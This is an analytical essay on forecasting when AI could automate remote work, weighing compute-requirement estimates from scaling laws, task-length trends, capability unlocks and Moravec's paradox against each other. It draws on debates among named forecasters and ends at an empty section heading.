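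They still disagreed about how many steps remained. Kokotajlo thought GPT-4 was already good at coding, and doubted that it was four OOMs and ten years away from something like a remote OpenAI engineer who thinks ten times as fast as a person. Cotra found four OOMs about right. She had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would turn into economic value. Kokotajlo answered that slow sales reflect the time it takes to build products around a model, not a lack of ability in the model. His point is fair, but it weakens the evidence for his own view, since a good result in the lab might not carry over to a real job.

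The figure of four OOMs came up elsewhere in 2023. One critic complained that a published distribution peaked around 1e35 FLOP, ten OOMs above GPT-4, or five jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two more jumps, or four OOMs, seemed much more reasonable to him. The forecaster replied that his own distribution centered on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, seven OOMs above GPT-4, and that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly three OOMs once better algorithms were included, which left about 2.3 jumps. They nearly agreed on the number of jumps and disagreed mostly about how many OOMs a jump contains.

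Developers have since covered much of those four OOMs. Grok 4 took 25 times as much physical compute as GPT-4, and two years of algorithmic progress at 3x to 16x a year puts it 2.4 to 3.8 OOMs ahead in effective compute. If the guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for one of 2026's largest models is right, the lead is now 3.2 to 5.4 OOMs. If algorithms have also improved at the faster rate, four OOMs beyond GPT-4 was too low for full automation of remote work. The people who proposed that figure were giving a most likely value or discussing an easier milestone, so this doesn't refute them. But low estimates can also be wrong, and a forecaster who counts from the frontier has to rule them out as models pass them.

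Cotra shortened her timeline again a little over a year after the dialogue. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI agents on realistic tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected models to reach the top scores within two or three years, but they seemed on course to do so in a year to a year and a half. She gave this as the main reason for the change. She also thought the progress was carrying over to real use with only a moderate delay, but she was less sure of this because programmers and machine-learning engineers seemed to benefit far more from agents than anyone else did.

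### Why Erdil updates less

Two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still make very different forecasts. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett compared what each had believed before studying AI. Erdil might have guessed 200 years for the economy to start growing by 30% a year, while Barnett would have said the late 21st century. Barnett suggested that perhaps they had just started from different priors and updated in the same way since, and Erdil agreed that this might be the explanation.

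Erdil also gives much less weight to the abilities that impress the critics. He argues that mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and that mathematics is only one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks in developing new technology. He told Barnett that the most informative development of the previous year was the growth of AI companies' revenue, which had slowed less than he expected as the companies got bigger.

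Erdil treats a high score in mathematics as almost equally probable whether the compute requirement is low or high, but fast revenue growth as somewhat more probable if it is low. This seems sensible, because customers pay only for work that is useful to them. Critics could also challenge him without relying on benchmarks, but they would have to show that the revenue so far is several times more probable under a low requirement. That would be hard, because useful tools could earn a lot of money in either case.

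Even a successful argument of this kind would leave part of Erdil's forecast unchanged. In the 2023 dialogue, he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote work would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. On the earlier growth path, even without better algorithms, the largest training run would pass 1e41 FLOP in the late 2080s. Delays as long as his therefore come from his doubt that scaling compute will work at all, not from a range that ends at 1e41. Critics of his 2025 essay have mostly challenged its economics and its view of automated research, and have said less about that doubt.

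### A ceiling from scaling laws

Epoch AI tried to estimate a compute requirement from data on existing models instead of from biology. Its Direct Approach, which supplied the requirements for Epoch AI's interactive model, starts from the same scaling-law formula as the 2024 paper on algorithmic progress, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The avoidable error, L − E, is how much worse a model predicts text than a perfect predictor would. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes gives an ideal judge a little evidence that the author is a machine, and on average that evidence equals the avoidable error.

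More compute reduces a model's avoidable error, so a judge needs a longer text to tell that the model wrote it. Epoch AI considers a model a strong candidate for transformative AI if experts can't tell its scientific papers from real ones. It polled its staff on how long the text should be, and their 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A typical paper has about 5,600. The staff also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal one.

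A worked example, calculated from Epoch AI's central values, shows what this implies:

1. Take a text of 21,000 tokens, the midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale. A human judge who needs that many corresponds to an ideal judge who needs about 400.
2. Suppose a judge is convinced once the odds reach nine to one. To avoid that within 400 tokens, the model's avoidable error has to be below ln(9)/400, or about 0.0055.
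3. With A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the usual approximation that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, the cheapest model that qualifies needs about 1e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

By the same formula, a model trained with 5e26 FLOP could pass for an expert for about 1,600 tokens, or 1,200 words.

Epoch AI calls its result a soft upper bound because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that need less compute than imitating everything people write. It therefore moved every estimate closer to 1e25 FLOP by multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7, which turns 1e34 into about 3e31. If the upper bound is correct, much of the top bin is implausible.

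However, the ceiling is extremely uncertain. With these constants, the avoidable error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, so requiring a text ten times as long raises the compute needed by 6.5 OOMs. The staff's interval for text length alone covers 13 OOMs of compute, or more than 9 after the 5/7 adjustment. Their guesses about human judges add more uncertainty, and Epoch AI says there isn't yet reliable data to check them against. The Direct Approach therefore gives a lower central estimate than the biological anchors, but it doesn't give a narrow range.

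The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the models researchers fitted it to. In the worked example, the model would need about 2e18 tokens of training text, which is almost certainly more than people have ever written. Researchers also fitted the law to internet text, while the milestone is about science.

Imitating text could also be the wrong target. Average error weights every token equally, so a model might match the style of a paper closely and still make a mistake that ruins the argument. A finished paper also leaves out most of the work behind it, including failed experiments and decisions about what to try next, so a model that can write like an expert may still be unable to do the expert's job.

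Critics can answer that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. With reinforcement learning, a model can get the right result without reproducing every habit of human writers. This is a good reason to think the ceiling is too high for tasks with results that are easy to check, but a much weaker one for jobs where nobody can quickly judge the work.

### A slope from task lengths

Another approach is to measure how the length of tasks that models can complete grows with training compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* paired METR's measurements of task length at 50% success with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Among the models with both figures, ten times as much training compute was associated with tasks about five times as long (a factor of 10^0.694).

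Suppose that a model can do tasks of 16 hours and that automating remote work requires tasks of 2,000 hours, about one working year. If task length grows about fivefold per OOM of compute, this 125-fold increase requires log(125)/0.694 = 3.0 more OOMs. If the model that reached 16 hours took about 1e27 FLOP, the requirement would be about 1e30 FLOP, at the top of the lowest bin. A separate fit to only four GPT models gives a growth factor of 3.2 per OOM instead of five, which raises the answer to 4.1 OOMs, or about 1e31 FLOP.

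The person who made the fit saw it as a reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence, defined as an AI able to do tasks that take a person 100 years. Extending the line to tasks of that length gives a requirement of around 1e35 FLOP. The most that seemed practical was 1e31, which would take half a million of NVIDIA's GB300 units a full year. At 1e31, the line corresponds to tasks that take a person 2.5 months. But METR counts hours of work, as a commenter pointed out, and 2.5 months of round-the-clock hours is close to a working year. The fit therefore implies that a very large training run could produce an AI able to do year-long tasks.

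Newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the slope overstates the effect of compute alone. Qwen2-72B, for instance, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. The fit is also fairly loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73), and release date correlated more closely with task length than compute did.

A larger test with 38 language models supports the same conclusion. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of using earlier models to predict the benchmark scores of later ones. For frontier models, the best forecast based on release date had a typical error of 8 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the best one based on compute. When they related scores directly to compute or date across all models, compute did better, with an error of 10 points against 15. This makes sense because compute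 and algorithms improve together at the frontier, so the date reflects both, but it is a poor guide to the scores of models that vary widely in size. Their compute figures covered only pre-training.

As a rough correction, suppose compute grew fivefold a year while algorithms improved by 3x to 16x a year. Each OOM of compute then came with another 0.7 to 1.7 OOMs of algorithmic gains. If both kinds of OOM equally lengthen the tasks models can do, going from 16-hour to 2,000-hour tasks with algorithms held fixed would take 5 to 8 OOMs of compute instead of three. Starting from 1e27, the requirement would be between 1e32 and 1e35.

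A compute requirement assumes a fixed level of algorithms, and on that basis the slope favors the middle bin and the bottom of the top one. This is a problem for anyone who uses the slope to argue for a narrow, low range. Critics can reply that nobody plans to freeze algorithms. If compute and algorithms keep improving together as they did in the data, an increase of three orders of magnitude in physical compute is the right number for estimating dates, and at fivefold growth a year developers would get there in a little over four years. That is a good argument about dates, but it depends on algorithmic progress continuing and doesn't show that the requirement itself is low.

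Recent models also seem to have done better than the trend line predicts. At 1.3e27 FLOP, it predicts tasks of just under four hours, while the best model measured in the spring of 2026 managed about 16 hours. The compute figure is a guess, but a result above the line is consistent with large gains from reinforcement learning. Commenters had warned that the slope would probably change once developers spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. One estimated that chips do about 12% of their maximum arithmetic during reinforcement learning, compared with about 40% in pre-training. If so, the same number of FLOP takes over three times as much chip time in reinforcement learning, which makes FLOP a poorer guide to cost than it used to be.

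This is still a long extrapolation, since no model in the fit came near 16 hours, let alone 2,000. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a program can often check the answer, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most remote jobs. A year-long programming project also differs from a year of managing people or dealing with clients. Another commenter got a similar answer, 3.5 OOMs from OpenAI's o3 to month-long tasks, but the compute figures were guesses generated by o3.

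Critics also reply that a forecaster should first ask how much compute it takes to automate AI research, because automated researchers would then improve algorithms much faster. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the median gain in the first year after full automation of AI research at about 6 OOMs of effective compute, which would cover most of the 5 to 8 OOMs in the corrected estimate. On this view, the compute needed to automate remote work matters less than the compute needed to automate AI research, and METR's software tasks are a better guide to the latter because much of AI research is programming. But the argument replaces a guess about compute with a guess about research speed, and Erdil rejects the idea that AI research will be much easier to automate than other remote work.

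## Estimating what is missing: the case for keeping the range wide

Defenders of the wide range can accept most of what critics claim about current models and still doubt that the compute requirement is low. Fully automating remote work means building AI that can do every remote job, so a model with nineteen of the twenty necessary skills falls short. If each skill appears once training compute passes some threshold, the compute needed for full automation is the highest of those thresholds. Models may already have passed the threshold for mathematics, but a forecaster learns little from that about the threshold for a skill that no model has yet.

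Erdil thinks people underestimate how many skills a job takes because they describe each job by its most visible task. He told Patel that travel agents book flights but spend most of their time on other things, so an AI that can book flights hasn't replaced them. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer consists of similar steps. Erdil replied that, by that reasoning, everything people do is just moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but combining them is hard.

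### Whether the missing skills arrive together

Grok 4's failure leaves a range from 5e26 to 1e41 FLOP. If one skill is missing and its threshold is equally likely to lie in any OOM of that range, the chance that 1e30 FLOP will be enough is 23%, as before. If three skills are missing and their thresholds are independent, all three have to lie below 1e30, and the chance falls to 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 1%. But if the same amount of compute produces all three skills, the chance stays at 23%.

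| Missing skills | Independent thresholds | Even odds on the two cases | Thresholds move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 12% | 23% |

With three independent thresholds, the median requirement rises from 7e33 to about 1e38 FLOP. All these figures are calculated from the assumed range and do not appear in any source.

A defender can't just adopt the 1%, though. The even prior was a guess about the whole job, so it already included the difficulty of the hardest skill, and applying it to each skill counts that difficulty several times. For three independent skills to have a 23% chance of all appearing by 1e30, each needs a 61% chance. The table is a warning to anyone who estimates the skills separately and then combines the estimates.

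If agency turned out to need only 1e28 FLOP, how far a forecaster should lower their estimates for the other missing skills would depend on how closely the skills' compute thresholds are correlated. Experience with people suggests lowering them a lot. Companies test programmers on short puzzles because people who solve them usually also do well on long projects. Besiroglu told Patel that the link between the two abilities is weaker in AI. In the spring of 2025, one of OpenAI's models was perhaps the best at competitive programming but not at helping people write software.

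Benchmark scores seem to contradict him. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single combination of scores, chosen to explain as much as possible of the differences between frontier models, accounts for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% to one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. However, the last paper also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing short programs and a test of hard general knowledge, though some of its pairwise comparisons use as few as five models. Ho and colleagues point to a second pattern in similar data, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which an earlier analysis called "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

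A strong common factor is still weak evidence that thresholds move together. Larger models do better at nearly everything, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the main component in such analyses will be a proxy for model size. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, reading ability and running speed would also correlate, because both improve with age. Two skills can improve together across models even if one reaches human level ten OOMs of compute before the other. The analysis also can't detect a skill that every model lacks, because scores that are all zero have no differences to explain.

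Some forecasters seem to assume that AI skills are partly linked. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Yet he gave slightly less than a 30% chance to full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. He would have had little reason to raise that figure if the skills were independent, but such progress in software should have made him much more confident if they all moved together.

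Reinforcement learning makes the question more pressing, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin lists how much this training improves other kinds of work among the main unresolved disagreements. If training on code also improves judgment in running a business or a research program, more of the same training might be enough. If not, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at open-ended work. He says the AI companies may know more from their own experiments, but they haven't published it.

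### Counting capability unlocks

Besiroglu and Erdil try to estimate what is still missing from the rate at which skills have appeared so far. Besiroglu told Patel that the past decade's nine or ten OOMs of growth in training compute had brought roughly three capability unlocks, his term for broad new skills. AI learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use language well, then to reason abstractly, including in code and mathematics. That is about one unlock per three OOMs. He thinks three or four OOMs of rapid growth remain. He named staying coherent over very long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images, sound and video as possible missing skills.

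A simple way to turn this count into probabilities is to model unlocks as a Poisson process, in which events occur randomly at a constant average rate, here one per three OOMs. With 3.5 OOMs left, the expected number of further unlocks is λ = 3.5/3, or 1.17. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ, or 69%. The chance of at least two is 33%, and the chance of at least three is 11%.

If only one skill is missing, the Poisson estimate is less pessimistic than the evolutionary prior. That prior, a truncated log-uniform, gives a 24% chance for the next 3.5 OOMs, which is between the Poisson figures for two and three missing unlocks. So a forecaster who trusts the count and thinks only agency is missing should reject the prior as too pessimistic. Erdil doesn't think only agency is missing. In his conversation with Barnett, he expected one more advance as large as the one in mathematics by the end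 of the decade, but guessed that it would be something other than agency and that it wouldn't be enough.

The number of unlocks depends heavily on who is counting. Someone might treat language and reasoning as one skill, or add image generation as a fourth:

| Unlocks in the past nine OOMs | At least one more | At least two more | At least three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 69% | 33% | 11% |
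| 4 | 79% | 46% | 21% |

Even if everyone agreed on a count of three, that is very little data for estimating a rate. The usual 95% interval for a Poisson rate would put the chance of at least one more event between 21% and 97%.

Dividing skills more finely also changes the answer, even if the forecaster does it consistently. Suppose every past and future unlock is counted as two smaller ones. The chance of getting the equivalent of one old unlock is almost unchanged at 68%, but the chance of two falls from 33% to 21%, and the chance of three from 11% to 3%. With many small steps, random variation averages out and progress per OOM becomes more predictable, so getting three unlocks' worth of progress from 3.5 OOMs is less likely.

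The unlocks also didn't arrive at even intervals. When reasoning models appeared in late 2024, most leading models still had less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so that unlock took less than half an OOM of additional physical compute. New methods mattered more than scale at that point, although finding them took experiments that also used compute.

Barnett suggested extrapolating by date instead. If AI had unlocked three domains in ten years and perhaps three or four were left, the rest might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that those ten years had included nine OOMs of compute growth, which can't happen again at the same speed, and Barnett agreed that this was a good point. Three more unlocks would arrive around 2035 at a rate of one every three years, but would take until about 2061 at one per three OOMs on the earlier growth path for compute.

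### Moravec's paradox and the skills evolution has optimized

Erdil expects the missing skills to be unusually hard, rather than a random sample of human abilities, because of Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over about a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000.

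Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more detailed version. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to store, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. The genome is therefore too small to encode the brain's knowledge directly, so evolution must have shaped the brain's design and learning procedure, which each person uses to learn within a lifetime. For skills that are both old and important for survival, selection has been strong enough and has lasted long enough to produce very good algorithms, so Erdil expects today's less efficient software to lag most on these skills.

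He suggests that variation among people can show which skills evolution has optimized, because natural selection tends to remove large differences in traits that matter for survival. Nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. People mistake the skills that everyone has for easy ones because they judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand out.

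Chess is his main example. He told Barnett that computers needed better software and about five OOMs more compute to get from a rating of 1200, an ordinary club player, to 2800, a world champion. People's brains don't differ by anything like a factor of 100,000 in size or energy use, so evolution can't have optimized people much for chess. If it had, their ratings would be much closer together. He puts common sense and carrying out plans in changing circumstances at the other extreme, because nearly everyone can do them to some extent.

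Erdil's rule of thumb may hold for robots but not for remote work. The jobs it most clearly marks as hard are plumbing, car repair and surgery, which nobody can do remotely. In his 2024 essay, he also listed substantial parts of senior management among the tasks he expected AI to do relatively early, because managing a large organization is a recent skill at which people vary enormously. But management partly consists of planning and adapting to events, and a few months later he considered that one of the main obstacles.

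Patel raised a similar doubt. He argued that long-term planning is what separates humans from other animals, so it must be recent, and by Moravec's reasoning AI should master it soon. Erdil thought planning was older, since animals already pursue long-term goals. In his view, language and culture set humans apart by giving each person much better material to learn from, and an AI with an animal's competence and today's knowledge might already amount to AGI. The argument depends on whether planning is old or new, and neither had much evidence about that.

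The chess example also raises a problem for Erdil. If people vary little at a skill, AI should pass quickly from the worst human level to the best, with few signs of progress beforehand. Erdil cites the lack of a clear upward trend in agency as a reason for pessimism, but if people vary little in agency, forecasters should expect to see no clear trend whether a breakthrough is near or far off.

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil also used the paradox to explain why computers' speed advantage is enormous at arithmetic, only about 1,000 times at translation, and almost gone when agents do research. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on skills that evolution has optimized more heavily. The pattern fits his theory, but we would probably see a similar one even if the theory were wrong, because engineers have had decades to speed up arithmetic and very little time to speed up agents.

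The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In his AI as Normal Technology essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks will show a negative relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers, even if there is none across all tasks. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until around 2012, when deep learning made it much easier within a couple of years.

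However, Narayanan doesn't side with the critics, since he thinks reasoning in open-ended fields such as law is also hard for AI because it depends on common sense and slow feedback. His objection removes one reason to expect particular skills to need extreme amounts of compute, but they still might. Erdil calls the variation rule one signal among many. It seems reasonable to use it to rank tasks, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether the next skill needs one more OOM of compute or ten.

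### Old gaps close and new ones appear

Erdil's other reason for expecting many missing skills is that earlier lists turned out to be too short. People used to think that an AI with a particular set of skills would transform the economy. AI then learned those skills, the transformation didn't happen, and people noticed other skills it lacked. As an example, he gave Barnett the questions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask about what happens when someone moves one of two stacked objects. Models have become much better at answering these but still can't replace workers.

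Erdil described two puzzles by Colin Fraser that reasoning models were failing in early 2025. In one, a single file in a numbered series contains a password, and the model is told that if any file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In the other, finding a password hidden among ten files pays $3 and opening each file costs $1. The best choice is not to play, but models usually played and lost money. Neither puzzle requires a long memory or specialist knowledge, so Erdil thought the failures showed a weakness other than losing track of a long conversation.

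Barnett accepted the examples but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that critics keep proposing tests that models fail and that models keep passing them soon afterward. He cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which models went from slightly better than guessing to better than the hired experts in about a year. He expected problems like Fraser's to be solved within a few years, while Erdil thought they would take longer.

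Some later evidence supports Barnett. In the spring of 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that models knew more than any person but had produced no interesting connections between fields. According to Wiblin, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known mathematical puzzle, using a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. Wiblin adds that the model worked methodically through the possible approaches rather than having a sudden insight, and that he had already expected AI to do well at mathematics. Even so, the result at least partly closed a gap that defenders had named little more than a year earlier.

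AI agents also became useful without the breakthrough that many people thought they needed. By late 2025, programmers were giving them substantial projects. This surprised Wiblin, who had seen no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. He thinks this happened because models had become less likely to fail at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step raises that chance to 90%. Agents that seem to lack a skill may therefore be failing because small errors accumulate, and ordinary scaling can reduce those errors.

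This works less well for jobs where nobody can say what the right next step is. Wiblin reports that agents remain much worse at messy work, such as running a café, than at well-defined tasks. He considers whether that gap is growing or shrinking to be one of the most important open questions, and knows of no measurement that would settle it.

Erdil also infers from AI's small economic effect so far that many skills must be missing. Barnett replied that the effect might stay small until all the necessary skills were present and then grow suddenly. The defenders' own argument supports Barnett. If most jobs need every skill on the list, an AI that lacks only one will automate few of them, so a forecaster would expect a small economic effect whether one skill were missing or ten.

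Lists of missing skills have also often led forecasters to underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers planned for every contingency. Models that learn from raw data made that assumption obsolete. The newsletter recommends reasoning from basic quantities instead, such as the brain's computing power. The Frey and Osborne example is a good reason to avoid extrapolating from today's weaknesses, and the same caution applies equally to the defenders' lists of weaknesses and the critics' lists of strengths.

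### Whether agency will look cheap in hindsight

Patel hoped that agency would take little extra compute because chatbots had taken 1% more, and the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models was also a small share of total compute at the time.

Besiroglu answered that such steps look simple only in hindsight. In 2015, he argued, a reasoning model would have seemed out of reach. To build one, a developer would have needed tens of thousands of chips, a data set of tens of trillions of words or word fragments, and ways to run the model fast enough to train it on its own attempts. He thinks agency may look just as simple in a few years, after a lot of equally difficult preparation.

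Patel is talking about the extra compute for the last step, while a compute requirement also includes everything that came before. If a base model the size of Grok 4 is good enough and agency takes 1% more, the requirement is 5.05e26 FLOP, practically the same as today's largest known run. If the base has to be a thousand times larger, the last step can still add just 1%, but the requirement is about 5e29 FLOP. We can't tell which case is right from the fact that past final steps took little compute.

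Patel's better argument is that language models are a foundation nobody had in 2015. Erdil answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, had also looked like a foundation. Researchers tried to extend its methods to mathematics and other fields without much success. But one language model can write contracts, fix programs and explain chemistry, a much wider range than AlphaZero's board games. Patel also pointed out that AlphaZero was never going to earn $100 billion. Besiroglu thought AI revenue was quite likely to reach that level and that this wouldn't change his mind much, though he said $500 billion would.

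One of Erdil's estimates supports Patel more than Erdil may have intended. He told Barnett that he was more than 80% sure that a trillion tokens of good data on making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to give existing models the agency they lack. Nobody has that data, and he doesn't know how expensive it would be to produce. But if he is right, existing models lack agency largely because they lack data, and the compute needed for agency may be close to the amount developers already use. His long timeline would then depend on how hard the data is to get. A range of FLOP can represent that difficulty only if people use compute to generate the data.

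Barnett suggested recording people at work to give models a starting point, then using reinforcement learning to improve on that, much as developers did for mathematics. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach. Its success would depend on transfer, meaning how far a model can apply what it learned in one setting to another. Barnett thought he and Erdil disagreed mostly about this. If transfer is good, a modest amount of new data might teach models several missing skills at once, so the thresholds for those skills would move together, but if it is poor, developers would have to work on each skill separately.

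### Benson-Tilsen's argument for spreading the dates

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends long timelines without counting either skills or FLOP. He was debating Abram Demski, who put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. They seem to have meant by AGI an AI capable of rapid self-improvement, which isn't quite the same milestone as automating remote work.

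Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. People should therefore admit that they know little about when the rest will come, and spread their probability over a long period.

He answers the objection that current models are strong evidence by saying that people have made only half of the necessary update. When a model does something impressive, they conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected. He says they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they had thought. If so, today's abilities are more likely than they had assumed in the case where human-level AI requires a lot of compute, and those abilities do less to narrow the range. Demski partly agreed, since he had once expected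 fluent conversation to come with much more understanding.

They also disagreed about what models learn from. Benson-Tilsen argues that published text contains people's results but very little of the thinking behind them, such as false starts and discarded half-formed ideas. Evolution selected brains on the outcome of whole lives, so it could improve mental processes whose benefits take years to appear. Demski thinks models can pick up enough of these habits from text and from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He pointed out that experimenters have trained models to roughly GPT-2's level on about as much text as a child encounters. This did not persuade Benson-Tilsen, because GPT-2 is far less capable than a person.

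An attendee compared Demski's side to a game of whack-a-mole, saying he dealt with each shortcoming as it came up but had no reason to think it would be the last. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again. He also worried that "creativity" was becoming a name for whatever models couldn't do yet. Both replies are good reasons to think the gaps will eventually close, but every retry takes time and compute, so they don't show that the total will be small.

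Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is more specific than his premises. He gave less than a 4% chance that what AI companies are doing now will lead to AGI by 2030. Someone who knew only the range of the compute requirement would give a higher chance. The truncated prior, with no improvement in algorithms, gives 20% for 2026 to 2030 because compute is growing so fast. To get below 4%, a forecaster must also believe that the missing ideas are rare and that more compute won't help much in finding them. Benson-Tilsen does believe this, and says that most researchers never have such an idea.

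He also said he would have found 15% by 2030 much less strange than Demski's 60%. Erdil's overall probability of matching the human brain by the end of the decade is also 15%. A forecaster can accept Benson-Tilsen's criticism of confident short timelines and still assign a substantial probability to human-level AI this decade.

### Rerunning the update with the defenders' likelihoods

Defenders can express this argument using the critics' three bins by treating today's abilities as only slightly less probable when the requirement is high. Suppose the likelihoods are 1 for requirements up to 1e30, 0.8 for those between 1e30 and 1e34, and 0.6 for those above 1e34. These numbers, like the critics', are invented. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities of 23%, 28% and 49% gives 0.23, 0.22 and 0.29, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 31%, 30% and 39%.

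The median requirement falls from 7e33 to about 4e32 FLOP, compared with 5e29 under the critics' likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. On the earlier growth path, without better algorithms, the largest training run would reach 4e32 FLOP in about 2045. This matches Erdil's date by coincidence, since he estimated his from revenue and chips. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the date is about 2032.

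The 0.6 is harder to justify than it looks. As before, suppose that today's abilities have a likelihood of 0.7 if one essential skill takes an extreme amount of compute, and 0.05 if the requirement is above 1e34 for some other reason. To average 0.6 across the top bin, a defender must assign about 85% of the bin's prior probability to the first case. With an even split, the average is 0.38 and the bin keeps 29% of the total probability, so the distribution is still wide.

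The defender must also explain why a single skill would require more than 1e34 FLOP. The range reached 1e41 only because of evolution's total computation, and most of that has no obvious connection to answering emails or managing a project. Moravec's paradox could provide the connection if much of evolution's search went into the abilities behind common sense and planning. Most of the top bin therefore depends on applying the paradox to office work, where the evidence for it is weakest.

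## Checking both sides against tests named in advance

The likelihoods in the last two sections were guesses, which people who already know a result can easily adjust to suit the answer they prefer. Tests named beforehand are harder to adjust. Between November 2023 and April 2025, most of the main participants said what would change their minds, and results from 2026 come close to several of those tests.

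### What would move the defenders

During the 2023 dialogue, Erdil considered an imaginary AI that had learned to pick up new video games. After training on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, it became decent at a first-person shooter, a genre it had never seen, in about an hour of play. Erdil said he would probably move substantially toward the others' dates if he saw this in 2025. Cotra and colleagues report that Cotra would have moved too, toward Kokotajlo's dates. The dialogue's introduction says the same of all three, but its closing summary says that Kokotajlo didn't consider transfer a crux.

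Cotra explained why transfer matters with the example of human brains, which evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. She thought models were nowhere near that flexible, and slightly doubted they would be within a decade. But she didn't think AI needed such flexibility to speed up AI research. She compared the likely first AI engineer to a grizzly bear, because training would give it instincts for code as specialized as the bear's inborn instincts for catching salmon.

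Besiroglu described a harder test to Patel in April 2025. He wanted a model to download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online store for computer games, and play it to the end. The game should be new enough that the model had seen no tutorials for it or discussion of earlier versions. He also wanted to see AI do tasks that take people a very long time, "not just in specific software environments".

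Erdil gave Barnett two tests of his own. One was a clear, rapid trend on an agency benchmark he could trust. The other was a sudden improvement at Pokémon games, especially those for which the model knew no walkthrough. Erdil and Barnett had been discussing Claude's attempt at Pokémon Red, where it was stuck in the Mount Moon cave for two or three days. Claude could probably have told a human player how to get out, but it didn't act on what it knew. Erdil said progress here would shift his view more than revenue growth had.

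Some achievements were too easy to serve as tests. For example, Erdil expected agents to be able to book flights by the end of 2025 and said in advance that this would mean little.

### How far each step would move them

Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AGI arrives in the third quarter of 2026. The three participants gave their probabilities of AGI by 2027 as each stage came true:

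| Stage reached, and when | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A bigger model that reads a screen and controls a mouse and keyboard (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A general assistant that works in the background (third quarter of 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A model that plays some video games decently on the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| An AI co-worker for millions of people, which doubles the productivity of AI researchers (third quarter of 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
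| An AI that does basically all of a company's AI research by itself (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The updates are more alike in odds than in percentages. Everything up to the AI co-worker multiplies Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7, while their starting odds differ by as much as a factor of 16. Up to that stage, they would have read the evidence in much the same way, and most of their disagreement came from their starting odds.

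Erdil's largest update, which multiplies his odds by 44, comes at the last stage in the table. He assumed that an AI doing all that work would already be AGI. He said he might update only slightly or not at all if the AI could do the research but couldn't take over the other tasks of running an AI company.

A model playing new games on its first try shifted everyone's views surprisingly little, by factors of 1.3 to 1.7. The stage was vague about how the model had been trained, and one participant assumed the games would resemble ones the model had already seen. A clear case of transfer would presumably count for more.

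### What the critics expected

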